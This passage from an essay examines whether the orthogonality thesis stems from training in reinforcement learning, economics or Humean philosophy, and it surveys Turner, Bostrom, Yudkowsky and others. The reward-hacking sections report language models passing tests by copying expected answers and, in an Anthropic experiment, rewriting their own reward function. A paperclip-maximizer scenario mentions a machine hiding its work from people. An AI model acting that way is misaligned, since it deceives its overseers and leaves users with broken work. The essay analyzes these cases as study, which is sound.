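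Sam also puts the causes in a different order. He says that many of the labs' early technical staff already believed that AI would surpass people and have alien motives, and that this belief "guided their early work". He traces the belief to Yudkowsky and the internet forum LessWrong, and he traces the idea of runaway machine intelligence back to 1965. On this account, researchers favored the early approach partly because it matched what they already believed. Years of watching reward-driven programs may well have strengthened this existing belief.

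The published arguments fit Sam's order better than Brown's. Bostrom argued from planning and search, not from reward, in a 2012 paper that came out before DeepMind's first well-known results with video games. Omohundro used microeconomics, and Wiener used stories about wishes. Reinforcement learning was an established field by 2012, and Legg and Hutter's definition was five years old, so the dates don't rule out some influence. But they make it likely that someone would have thought of the orthogonality thesis without reinforcement learning.

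Brown and Sam are also explaining a fear that machines will have goals of their own, which differs from the orthogonality thesis. A very intelligent language model with no final goal would be reassuring, but it would not show that a very intelligent paperclip maximizer is impossible.

### Reinforcement learning returns

In August 2024, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated real reinforcement learning on a language model "in an open domain, at scale". Companies used a weaker form, in which they asked people to choose between pairs of answers, trained a second model to predict those choices, and rewarded the language model for answers that the second model scored highly. Karpathy called such a score "just a vibe check" and said that language models soon learned to exploit it. He thought real reinforcement learning was difficult in open domains because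 many tasks, such as summarizing an article, have no clear measure of success like winning a game.

In computer programming, a computer can run the code and check whether it passes a set of tests. Brown himself describes how companies now train models with such checks, and quotes Sam's opinion that the results have "utterly and permanently transformed" software engineering. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, refers to a "pivot to RL" and considers the language models that came before it especially nice. It also predicts that a future AI modelled on the brain will have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games, than with language models. So someone can know about language models and still expect machines that pursue goals.

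Brown thinks a coding system's goals are too trivial to worry about, since its only goal is to write a program that passes the tests. But passing the tests is not quite what the programmer wanted, because a model can also pass by copying the expected answers into its code, which leaves the programmer with a useless program.

Sam has a better reply. He suspects that the labs are making their own assumptions come true, perhaps without meaning to, which resembles Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' point about engineers who build machines to fit the standard model. But the resulting agents are still evidence about what people build, and their designers' bad reasons for making them do not make them safer.

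It can be hard to tell bias from expertise here. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn from their own experience. His career may have prejudiced him against language models or taught him what they lack.

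### Whether systems want their reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that it is usually a mistake to equate a system's goal with whatever its reward function rewards, as one might naturally do with the robot in the greenhouse example. During training, reward strengthens whatever processes in the system led to it, and these need not include any thought of reward.

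Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of recognizing trash, picking it up and dropping it in the right place. If the robot later worked out what the button does, it would have little reason to press the button itself, because it cares about clearing up trash, and pressing would gradually make it care about buttons.

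Turner argues that selecting the systems that get the most reward need not produce systems that want reward. Natural selection favored organisms that spread their genes, yet spreading genes is not what people mainly want. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably comes with it. Suppose the greenhouse robot steers by camera, and a red lamp hung above the seedlings throughout its training. It might learn to water whatever is under a red lamp. If someone then hangs the lamp over the fuse box, the robot will water the fuse box, though no engineer ever rewarded it for that. In the terms of *Two notions of a goal*, the reward was a "success metric", while the lamp marks the "target state" that the robot steers towards.

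Turner's argument has exceptions. Value iteration finds the policy with the most reward because it takes every state into account, but a real machine that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. AIXI pursues reward by definition, and Turner doubts that real systems come to resemble AIXI as they improve. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to algorithms that adjust a policy directly without building a model of the world. A machine that searched for the plan with the highest predicted reward could more plausibly be said to want reward.

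He also gives the clearest evidence that studying this field can mislead people. He wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and "still believed" that reward was the goal, a claim he says many textbooks make. This is one man's testimony, and he blames his field for the belief that trained systems want reward, not for the belief that they could want anything. But it does show how the way a field describes its subject can convince people of something the mathematics doesn't support.

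The correction does not support the convergent-ends view. If reward doesn't fix a system's goal, engineers have less control over the goal than they thought, and the robot with the lamp is no kinder than one that wants to water seedlings. The correction also counts against Brown's reassuring inference that language models lack goals because their training scores one word at a time. Turner says such scores also shape a system without describing it, so a model trained to predict words could have picked up goals from the people whose words it predicted.

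### Later evidence

Language models have since become notorious for "reward hacking", and some readers took this as proof that Turner was wrong. He replies on his website, TurnTrout, that the phrase covers two kinds of behavior. In the first, a model finds an unintended way to do well at the task, such as copying the expected answers into its code. In the second, a model wants reward for its own sake. It would choose reward over completing the task, and might rewrite the reward function to give itself the highest possible reward. He says that nearly all the observed cases are of the first kind.

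Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards altering its own reward function. By his count the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, which is very rare given that the researchers were encouraging it. But the experiment tested only tampering. A model could also want reward and pursue it simply by doing what earns it. Turner admits that nobody knows how to test reliably for this, since different motives can lead to identical behavior. Even a model that writes about getting a higher reward while it works may be using the word "reward" loosely.

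Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that a system would form its main goals before it had a concept of reward, much as children love their friends before they hear about brain chemistry. But language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Some of that text says that clever AIs crave reward, and the models might imitate this stereotype. Turner explains that in 2022 he was most comfortable thinking about a robot that learns from scratch, and didn't yet understand language models well. This is the kind of error Brown describes, except that it led Turner to expect less reward-seeking rather than more.

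### Whether the formalism misleads

A Markov decision process allows any reward function, but this is no more evidence for the orthogonality thesis than the freedom to choose any utility function in expected-utility theory. Practical experience is better evidence, because it could have turned out differently. If intelligence reliably brought good goals with it, then beyond some level of ability a system should become harder to train towards bad ones, however large the reward. The engineer's robots, for example, would keep drifting back to the seedlings. DeepMind's programs became far better than any human at Go without, as far as anyone can tell, acquiring any goals beyond Go. This modestly supports the possibility version of the thesis. The support would be stronger if the programs had information about people, because without it they have had no opportunity to become kind.

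The formalism therefore correctly shows that the same learning algorithm can train systems towards very different ends. It misleads people who treat it as a description of the trained system, because they will expect to find a single goal, identical to the reward and separable from everything the system knows. Turner's argument gives them good reason not to expect this. With language models, reinforcement learning also starts from a system that has already learned from a great deal of human writing, and the effect of a given reward depends on what the system has already learned. An engineer who has only trained systems from scratch should therefore be cautious about applying her experience to language models.

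## Philosophical argument: whether orthogonality needs Hume

An engineer can train a system towards almost any reward, but a system that understood enough might see that some goals are not worth having and drop them. David Hume's account of motivation is the best-known reason to think it would keep them. Philosophy students usually learn this account early, so if the orthogonality thesis depends on it, the seminars a person attended might strongly influence whether she believes the thesis.

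### What Hume claimed

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), set out to prove that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". Through reason we learn what is the case, and in particular what causes what. Such facts move us only if we already care about one of the effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and buy things at the market. If he cared about neither, the total would not move him to act. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

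Hume also thought that reason cannot criticize a desire. In his view, a desire cannot be false because, unlike a belief, it does not represent the world. We might loosely call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a mistake about the facts, as when I long for a fruit until you convince me that it tastes bad. We might also call it unreasonable if we choose means that won't work. But someone who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch his finger may have made neither mistake, and the same is true of a paperclip maximizer.

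Hume didn't think that people were much like this. He listed benevolence and kindness to children among natural human instincts. These desires are often calm, and reasoning feels calm too, so people mistake the desires for conclusions of reason. This similarity would lead people to believe that reason makes them kind even if reason had no such power. Hume's debunking argument is more than 250 years older than Bostrom's.

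### The modern Humean theory

*The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith, 1987) is the most influential modern defence of the Humean view. On this view, whatever motivates an action always includes a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, I walk to the kitchen because I want tea and believe there is some there. Smith's argument depends on "direction of fit". If my belief doesn't match the world, I should change the belief, but if my desire doesn't match the world, I try to change the world. Anyone with a motive has a goal, and to have a goal is to be in a state that disposes you to make the world match it, which is a desire.

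Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, calls the Humean view "pretty standard" in the philosophy of mind and notes that Smith calls it a "dogma". But the view has always been challenged. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith, the philosopher Philip Pettit objected that Smith had missed the central issue and had not settled it in the Humeans' favor.

A blog post, *Moral Motivation*, suggests that the Humean theory of motivation is either trivial or false. If "desire" covers anything that can move a person, then every action involves a desire, but that is no objection to moral realism. In the ordinary sense of "desire", though, people sometimes want to do something, judge that it would be unjust, and refrain because of that judgement. A Humean can answer that these people have a calm desire to be just. It is hard to see what observation would show which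 side is right.

The theory also leaves open where desires come from. If everyone who fully understood suffering came to want less of it, every kind act would still involve a desire and a belief, as Smith's theory requires, but understanding would have produced the desire. To derive the orthogonality thesis from the theory, one must also assume that an agent can reason arbitrarily well without acquiring new final goals. Hume would have accepted this assumption, but a modern Humean about motivation need not.

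In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith still thinks that Hume was right about motivation, but also thinks that reason can criticize what we want for its own sake. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, he suggested that if everyone's desires survived such criticism, everyone would desire the same things. He now calls his earlier argument for this a dead end, and instead argues from the nature of agency that all reflective agents are subject to moral requirements. This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because an agent can be subject to a requirement and ignore it. But a student who learned the Humean theory from Smith would not have learned that all ultimate goals are equally reasonable.

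### Kantians and Parfit

Immanuel Kant's followers think that reason can motivate by itself. *A Defence of a Humean View of Motivation* describes the disagreement as being about whether beliefs alone can be the original source of some motives, such as prudence and morality. Smith cites Kant's theory and the one in Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) as examples of theories that base morality on reason.

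Nagel began with prudence. If I learn that my tooth will ache next month unless I see a dentist, I may make an appointment although nothing hurts now. A Humean says that I must already want to be comfortable next month. Nagel thought that I might want this only because I recognize that my future pain gives me a reason to act. He argued that we can recognize other people's pain as a reason in a similar way, because they are as real as our own future selves.

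Christine Korsgaard questioned Hume's account of means, the part of his view that seems safest. A man may want healthy teeth, know that he needs a dentist, and still not go. We call him irrational, so reason apparently requires him to go even though his desire and belief didn't move him to. If reason can require us to take the means to our ends, she saw no good grounds for deciding in advance that it has no bearing on the ends themselves.

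These arguments are about agents that can consider reasons. *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), a post on Oxford University Press's blog, points out that a "myopic machine" might be extremely good at achieving its goals without that ability. Even if Kantian reasoning leads all reflective agents to the same values, it may not affect a machine that never reflects.

Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about his pain on future Tuesdays, though he knows it will be just as bad then. Since the man need not be mistaken about any facts, Hume would have to say that his preference is not unreasonable, which most people find hard to accept. Bostrom needs only the weaker claim that such a man could be intelligent.

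*The domain of orthogonality*, a post by a reader of Bostrom, questions even this. The man would do very badly at minimizing his suffering over his whole life, because he would keep moving pain to Tuesdays, but that isn't his goal. A better reason to doubt that he is a perfect planner is that he keeps making plans he will want to undo. On Monday he will happily arrange agony for Tuesday to avoid an ache on Wednesday, but on Tuesday he cares about the agony in the normal way and would rather have the ache. We can remove this flaw by imagining someone who doesn't care about Tuesday's pain on Tuesday either. His preferences would be even stranger, but he would plan more consistently.

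### The argument the thesis has to block

Hume matters to the orthogonality thesis mainly because his theory blocks an argument against it. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), calls this the "motivating belief objection". Its moral version runs roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently intelligent agent will have true beliefs about what is morally right.
2. Anyone who believes that an act is right is motivated to do it.
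3. Therefore, a sufficiently intelligent agent will be motivated to do what is right.

To conclude that the agent will behave well, one must also assume that this motive is stronger than its other motives.

Humeans reject the second premise because they think a belief can't motivate anyone without a desire. Some of them accept that moral judgements always motivate, but they infer that these judgements are not simply beliefs and must express desires. On this view, the argument fails at the first premise, because an agent could learn every fact without making a moral judgement.

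Dung tries to block the argument without relying on Hume. He grants the second premise in its strongest form, a moral internalism with no exceptions for irrational or psychologically unusual people. He then considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but don't care about it, as might be true of a professor who writes excellent ethics papers. Strong internalists don't deny that such a professor could exist, but they say that because he is unmoved, he isn't really making moral judgements when he calls an act wrong, or that he lacks the relevant concepts.

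If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would likewise imply only that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting". His reply is persuasive if internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A defender of convergent ends could instead make a psychological claim, that any mind able to follow the arguments in those ethics papers would come to care about their conclusions. That claim would help the defender much more, but internalism does not imply it.

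### Chalmers on Hume and Kant

The philosopher David Chalmers raised the question in 2010, two years before Bostrom published *The Superintelligent Will*. He was discussing how to give good values to machines that would design even more intelligent machines. He noticed that he had been assuming intelligence and values are independent, which Hume would accept but Kant would not.

Chalmers thought that if Kant was right, a very intelligent machine might reject its designers' values as irrational. This would make the machine harder to control, but its own values might be better. On Kant's specific view, a fully rational being is also fully moral, so rapid growth in intelligence could bring rapid growth in morality.

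Chalmers listed several ways the inference from greater intelligence to better morals could fail. A system might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. Even if intelligence does influence values, it need not make them more moral. Chalmers sympathized more with Hume, but he was not certain.

In a footnote, Chalmers wrote that it is certainly possible to build a machine that keeps its goals separate from its reasoning about facts and means, at least if the machine is limited. He did not find it obvious that every AI would be like this, that human beings are, or that it would be an effective way to build an AI. So a Humean design may be possible even if Hume was wrong about people. This supports the possibility version of the thesis only if such a design can become highly intelligent, and it does not support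 the tendency version.

Oxford University Press adds that convergence might not be good for us. Superintelligences trying to understand the universe might discover a cosmic purpose that changes what they all want, and that purpose might have nothing to do with human beings. A machine designed to be friendly could then conclude that we don't matter.

### Three ways to do without Hume

Bostrom says his orthogonality thesis "can draw support" from the Humean theory but doesn't presuppose it. He gives three ways it could be true even if Hume was wrong.

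**Overriding desires.** Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent could have another desire that outweighs them. For example, people who sincerely believe that they should give more to charity often buy something for themselves instead. Many internalists also accept that other motives can defeat moral ones, as Dung notes.

Danaher expects a staunch moral realist to reply that moral beliefs are the ones most likely to be overwhelmingly motivating. This wouldn't be enough to refute the possibility version, because moral motivation would have to outweigh competing desires of any strength in every sufficiently intelligent agent. The realist might argue that moral motivation gets stronger as understanding improves, until it outweighs any rival desire. Bostrom doesn't rule this out. But people who understand morality better don't reliably act better, and the realist would have to explain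 why that changes at higher levels of intelligence.

A reader in an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* complained that this way of avoiding Hume is hair-splitting. The reader argued that we can measure a motive's strength only against other motives, so if a desire could always outweigh motivating beliefs, those beliefs motivate only weakly, and Hume is close enough to right. This is a fair point about how agents with such desires behave, but avoiding Hume requires only that some possible agents have them. Moral beliefs could still be very powerful in other agents, including most people.

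**Intelligence without the motivating beliefs.** A very intelligent agent might never acquire the beliefs that would motivate it to be good. Danaher compares this with an argument by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who claimed that evolution selects creatures for survival, whether or not their beliefs are true. A machine might similarly achieve its goals without having true beliefs about everything. Danaher thinks this claim is hard to defeat, because Bostrom only needs it to be possible that the machine lacks true moral beliefs.

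*The domain of orthogonality* gives the most detailed objection. A machine that wants to turn the world into paperclips has to predict what people will do to stop it. If moral truths influence what people do, the machine can't predict people well without learning those truths. And if the truths motivate anyone who learns them, the machine will stop. The post lists three exceptions to this objection. The machine might hide its work until it was too late, it might be so powerful that it could ignore people, or it might know moral truths only implicitly, which might not be enough to motivate it. The post also labels this part of its reasoning "motivated".

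To predict people, a machine has to know their moral beliefs, but it doesn't have to share them. An atheist can predict that a devout neighbour will fast on a certain day without believing that God wants anyone to. In an unfamiliar situation, the machine might have to follow the neighbour's moral reasoning to its conclusion, just as we might predict a mathematician's answer by solving the problem ourselves. Even then, it could treat the result as only a prediction of what the neighbour will think. A realist can insist that following the reasoning correctly already means believing it, but that makes genuine moral belief much easier to acquire than most internalists allow.

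**Minds without beliefs or desires.** Finally, Bostrom suggests that a system could be so alien that nothing in it clearly functions as a belief or a desire. Hume's theory would then not apply to it, and neither would an argument that begins with its moral beliefs. Danaher finds such a system hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as functioning like a belief.

Natural selection can produce ingenious designs without having beliefs, but it doesn't predict or plan ahead, as anything intelligent in Bostrom's sense must. A system that predicts the weather must contain something that varies with the weather it expects, and that is close to a belief. If it also chooses plans that lead to paperclips, something in it has much the same role as a desire. Another participant in the online discussions similarly complained that it is hard to see how anything could reason about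 means and ends without some sort of desire. This route is the weakest of the three, but the other two don't depend on it.

### Whether the definition brings Hume back

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at working out facts and means, which is the role Hume gave to reason. A critic can therefore say that the definition brings back the Humean theory that Bostrom claims not to need. One participant in the online discussions argued that if intelligence is by definition what produces beliefs and not desires, the thesis assumes what it sets out to prove. Danaher observes that philosophers sometimes call a person irrational for wanting above all to count blades of grass, whereas economists usually do not, and that Bostrom is closer to the economists.

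But a definition of intelligence doesn't settle which goals intelligent minds could have, just as a definition of height that leaves out weight doesn't stop tall people from usually being heavier. (Whether arguments for AI risk use "intelligence" in the same sense throughout, the subject of *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, is another matter.)

The charge of relying on Hume is fairer against some of the arguments that people add to the definition. One of Dung's replies is that a machine whose only final goal is paperclips has no motive to improve its goals, because something can motivate it only by contributing to goals it already has. Dung attributes this reasoning, which is very nearly Hume's theory, to defenders of the thesis and makes his reply conditional on it. Nagel would say that the machine might simply recognize a reason to change its goals. Anyone who has come to distrust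 her Humean training should therefore not count Dung's reply as independent support. She can still use Dung's point about amoralists, or Bostrom's about overriding desires, since both allow that moral judgements motivate.

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong sets aside the literature on moral realism, because experiments cannot currently settle it, and instead asks what goals people could build into a machine. Nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to refuse to detonate because people will die, and Armstrong asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different. This question doesn't assume Hume's view of reason, although a reader's guess about the bomb may well depend on what she already thinks about reason.

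### The effect of doubting Hume

Some readers of *Superintelligence* see no real difference between the two theories. The reader who complained about hair-splitting suggested that the Humean theory amounts to saying that the thoughts that predict events are separate from the thoughts that motivate action, which makes it sound much like Bostrom's thesis. But a person can consistently accept either one without the other:

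| | Almost any goal can go with high intelligence | High intelligence rules out most goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Every action needs a desire** | Intelligent agents can keep whatever desires they start with | Enough reasoning gives all agents the same desires |
| **Some beliefs motivate by themselves** | An agent can lack those beliefs or want something else more | Every intelligent agent has those beliefs, and they always win |

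Suppose a philosopher is 80 per cent confident in the Humean theory. She thinks the possibility version of the thesis is 95 per cent likely if the theory is true and, because of Bostrom's other routes, 80 per cent likely if it is false. She should then give the thesis a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 92 per cent. Later she learns that she accepted the Humean theory largely because her teachers did, and her confidence in it falls to 50 per cent. Her confidence in the thesis falls only to 87.5 per cent.

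A colleague who thinks the other routes are poor might give the thesis only a 30 per cent chance if Hume was wrong. The discovery in the previous example would then lower his confidence in the thesis from 82 per cent to 62.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the damage depends mostly on how good the case for the thesis is without Hume. Each of Bostrom's routes explains how the thesis could survive if Hume was wrong, but doesn't give a positive reason to believe it, so someone whose only reason was Hume would still have to find another.

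It is also unclear how often a philosophical education has this effect. Economics students can finish a degree without hearing anyone question whether goals are given, but students who read Hume on motivation usually read Kant too, and may have a teacher who prefers Kant. Philosophy is therefore closer than economics to the contrast between Oxford and Harvard that troubled Cohen. A Humean who knows that equally able people learned the opposite elsewhere has some reason to be less sure of Hume. This is a weaker reason to doubt that a brilliant machine could want paperclips, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, the machine might lack those beliefs or have a stronger desire for paperclips.

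## Personal testimony: how individual thinkers came to accept or reject orthogonality

A few people have publicly described how they came to believe or doubt something like the orthogonality thesis. Like case reports in medicine, their accounts can show what may lead a person to either view, but not how often it does.

Yudkowsky is the most useful case because he initially rejected orthogonality. As a teenager he believed that a superintelligence would be moral simply because it was intelligent. Some of his messages from that period survive, so readers can compare them with his later memories.

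### Yudkowsky's early view

In September 2008 Yudkowsky began a series of posts about his past mistakes. The opening post, *My Childhood Death Spiral*, traces his early view to arguments with his parents. When he questioned Judaism, for example, they told him that experience mattered more than logic and that he would understand when he was older. He decided that people who belittled intelligence didn't understand it. When someone later suggested that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he took this as another case of belittling intelligence. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and nobody can explain moral puzzles to a chimpanzee, so it seemed to him that superintelligence "would necessarily imply supermorality".

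He was in a hurry to build one. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, a message to a mailing list, announced an essay that included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. (The Singularity is the point at which minds smarter than ours change the world in ways we can't predict.)

By 1997 he had an argument for this, which Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs from memory:

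1. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of zero, so this possibility makes no difference to an expected-utility calculation.
2. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning.
3. People still disagree about what the meaning is, so we need a superintelligence to find it.
4. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do, if anything is.

He also answered the worry that the machine would kill everybody by arguing that either killing everybody would be right, or nothing was right, in which case building the machine couldn't be wrong.

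Yudkowsky was therefore already using expected utility while he held the convergent-ends view. This counts against the idea that anyone who learns to calculate expected utilities will find the orthogonality thesis obvious. But he says that at the time he thought of utility as a sort of stuff that outcomes contain, rather than as a description of an agent's preferences. He had learned the calculation without the part of the economists' model that puts no limit on what an agent can want. He also assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it, which is a very strong form of moral internalism.

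### How he changed his mind

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky dates his first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. By his own reasoning this didn't matter, because if life is meaningless then nothing is right, including respecting people's preferences. He kept thinking about it anyway, because he was a perfectionist and felt he owed something to Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute and presumably preferred not to die. He began working out how a programmer might give a machine a backup morality, in case it didn't discover one for itself.

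In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) left open whether an AI would be benevolent and described designs that might make it so. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says he still thought of this work as a contingency plan. Having the plan made it easier to doubt his old view, because he could admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and later 20 per cent, without giving up his life's work. He thinks he conceded too slowly, and partly blames an instinct to protect positions we have defended in public.

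The final break came in 2002 or later, from a science-fiction story Yudkowsky was trying to write, as he admits with embarrassment in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. In the story, a mindless physical effect forced a particular outcome to happen, along with whatever had to happen first. Until then he had thought mainly about the contrast between natural selection and human intelligence. This third example made him notice that all three confine the future to a small range of the possible outcomes. He called anything that does this an "optimization process". He now thought such a process could steer the future anywhere, given the right utility function. He concluded that the AI he had wanted to build in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and filled the universe with useless tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

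### How far to trust the account

Yudkowsky warns that he isn't sure of the order or even the years of these events, and that he can't stand reading his old writing. One commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* remembered the change happening about a year earlier.

Yudkowsky's surviving messages also differ in places from his later memories. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, he recalls that in 1996 he would have been loath to define intelligence at all. But in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), he claimed to have a "technical definition" of smartness, based on what a mind can see as obvious, invent and comprehend. In 2008 he denied that learning about superintelligence had been a thunderbolt, but ten years earlier he had written in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that "my world was altered" when he read about it in a library book. In both versions he knew at once what he would do with his life,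 so the discrepancies are small, but they suggest that he later remembered his younger self in a way that suited his new opinions.

Even a perfect memory might not reveal why he changed his mind. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and they strongly favored the pair on the far right. When asked why, nobody mentioned its position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behavior by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an onlooker would.

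Yudkowsky had strong opinions about what causes false beliefs. The collection that now contains these posts, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, presents his history as an illustration of irrational belief. A story in which vague thinking gives way to precise thinking suits that purpose, and it may also be accurate.

He also points out that if he had reached a dead end, readers would probably never have heard from him. The same selection effect applies to conversion stories in general. Suppose that 90 out of 100 believers in the orthogonality thesis absorbed it from their lecture notes, and the other ten came to accept it after years of argument. Only those ten would have a story to tell, so someone who read only the published stories would conclude that people usually come to believe the thesis because of arguments.

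### Argument or a change of frame

Parts of Yudkowsky's account do sound like a change of frame. He says that people who define intelligence as achieving goals can still ask whether some goals are better than others, or whether an AI might realize that its goals aren't what its programmers meant. Once he thought in terms of confining the future to a small range of outcomes, such questions "somehow don't translate". He considers this an improvement, but a question may be a good one even if a particular vocabulary can't express it. It is also a little worrying that one of his three examples was imaginary.

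One of his readers, a commenter called Roko, objected that his own mind was not an optimization process of this kind, and that a person with a new hammer sees nails everywhere. But another, called Shane, couldn't see what the fuss was about, perhaps because he had always thought about AI "in terms of equations and algorithms". A counter-debunker would expect Shane's comment from someone whose training had made the idea feel obvious, although that training might equally have helped him see something true. A reader of *That Tiny Note of Discord* saw a change of frame as early as the doubt of 2000, when Yudkowsky began to ask what particular people prefer as well as what is right.

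However, Yudkowsky also found a mistake in his old reasoning. He had assumed, without noticing, that an argument able to compel any mind would be an argument about what people call "right". This assumption needs defending, and one can see that without using the concept of a utility function.

Yudkowsky, in *Could Anything Be Right?*, gives further arguments that don't rely on utility maximizers. He had once expected a superintelligence that began with no information about morality to work out what was right. But it would need some procedure, and a programmer who knows nothing about morality has no reason to expect one procedure to succeed rather than another. He also considers a morality that no human would ever find appealing, however long they thought about it, and doesn't see how it would differ from a stone tablet that reads "Thou shalt murder". These arguments are effective against his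 old view, though the first is much weaker against a machine that has learned from human writing.

He wrote these arguments down years after he had changed his mind, and he says only that the one about the tablet "might have shaken" his younger self. The arguments may justify his current belief without having caused it. Similarly, Joyce's pill-taker can read a history of Waterloo to justify a belief that a pill gave him.

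The dates also suggest that the idea of an optimization process didn't start the change. Yudkowsky was already doubting his old view in 2000, and by 2001 he had published a long document on how to make an AI benevolent. If he has the order roughly right, the idea led him to fully abandon a belief he was already giving up for other reasons.

A rival explanation involves religion rather than economics or computing. Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, suggests that Yudkowsky and many other early rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong, learned many of their core lessons from disagreeing with religious believers, often including their parents. Yudkowsky did disagree with his parents, but by his own account those disagreements first led him to expect that a superintelligence would be good. Because his upbringing could have led to either belief, it does little to explain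 why he later accepted orthogonality.

### Giving up the utility maximizer

*Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, describes a change of mind in the other direction. The writer had come away from Yudkowsky's essays with a very high estimate of the danger from AI, and lowered it after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In discussing the "genealogy of this debate", the post argues that many people formed their fears when a utility maximizer was by far the easiest kind of general intelligence to imagine.

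The main example is Bostrom's description of how programmers might use an advanced AI. They would write a formal test of success and let the machine search for anything that passed it. We would get the first solution it found, even if that involved turning the planet into paperclips. By 2024 programmers could describe what they wanted in ordinary English, and the AI was remarkably good at understanding them. The post calls Bostrom's formal test a relic of an earlier programming culture.

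This is reasonable evidence of what Bostrom found natural to imagine in 2014, but weaker evidence about the orthogonality thesis, which the post never mentions and which doesn't depend on AI systems being utility maximizers.

Besides the origin of the fear, the post cites research on very small language models, which learned to complete a phrase by checking whether it had appeared earlier in the text and copying what came next. This doesn't look much like a search through possible worlds for the one with the highest utility. The writer accepts that larger systems might still carry out such a search.

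The writer admits in the post to having kept the high estimate for months, partly to avoid embarrassment and partly for fear of losing standing among rationalists. Lowering it felt a little like leaving a religion, though the loss of standing never really happened. The writer adds that "wishful thinking and contrarianism" probably help sustain the new, more optimistic view.

If this account is right, a belief may first become common in a group because of a frame, and some members who come to doubt the frame keep the belief because they want to belong. Since the writer admits to ulterior motives on both sides, the change of mind is very weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. The research on small language models is better evidence, because anyone can check it without knowing why the writer found it persuasive.

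### A student of Herbert Simon

Craig Kaplan does not believe the orthogonality thesis, although he did his doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon University with Herbert Simon, who thought that reason can find means but cannot choose ends. Kaplan later built a system that pooled many people's forecasts of the stock market, and he now owns the website superintelligence.com.

In 2026 Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, debated the orthogonality thesis with Kaplan. Kaplan said that "the smarter an intelligent entity becomes, the more thoughtful it is". Shapira asked him to consider a "slaughter bot" that was also much smarter than humans. Kaplan thought it would be smart enough to realize that killing everybody isn't a good purpose. He said that people who see a nice flower don't wipe out all the flowers just because they can.

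Kaplan clearly rejects the tendency version of the thesis. His answer about the slaughter bot comes close to rejecting the possibility version too, since Shapira had specified what the machine was for, although Kaplan may only have been predicting the likely outcome. He doesn't rely on intelligence alone to keep people safe. He puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent and wants to reduce it to below 0.01 per cent with networks of AIs that check each other's work. His comparison with flowers is not very reassuring, because people destroy flowers to build car parks.

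Kaplan's case seems to show that a person can have the training without accepting the orthogonality thesis. Simon's own view of reason is very close to the thesis, but other things he taught could have led Kaplan away from it. Kaplan says that the same principles of cognitive science govern people and advanced AI, and that this was the subject of his work with Simon. Someone who learned that might well expect a very clever machine to resemble a thoughtful person. A defender of the thesis might call this anthropomorphism, but Kaplan has a theory about why human and artificial minds should be alike. He also has a plan for safe superintelligence to promote, which gives him a motive for optimism.

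Kaplan studied with Simon and does not accept the thesis, so not all of Simon's students accept it. Studying with Simon could still make people more likely to accept it, just as smoking is dangerous even though some smokers reach old age in good health. To test this, one would have to ask Simon's other students and compare their answers with those of people who studied something else.

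## Surveys and experiments: whether academic training shapes the belief

Kaplan's case involves only one student and one teacher. Nobody seems to have published a study, randomized or not, that compares how readily people with different educations accept the orthogonality thesis. The two forum polls on orthogonality had only a couple of dozen respondents, and they were about what the thesis implies, not whether it is true.

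There is better evidence on related questions. Philosophers have answered surveys about Hume and moral motivation, AI researchers have said whether they expect future systems to have goals, and economists have tested for more than forty years whether studying economics changes people.

### What philosophers believe

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the largest survey of professional philosophers' opinions. In late 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, to take part, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey. Four of the questions concern premises used to argue for or against the orthogonality thesis. The survey's website, PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, gives the number who answered each one.

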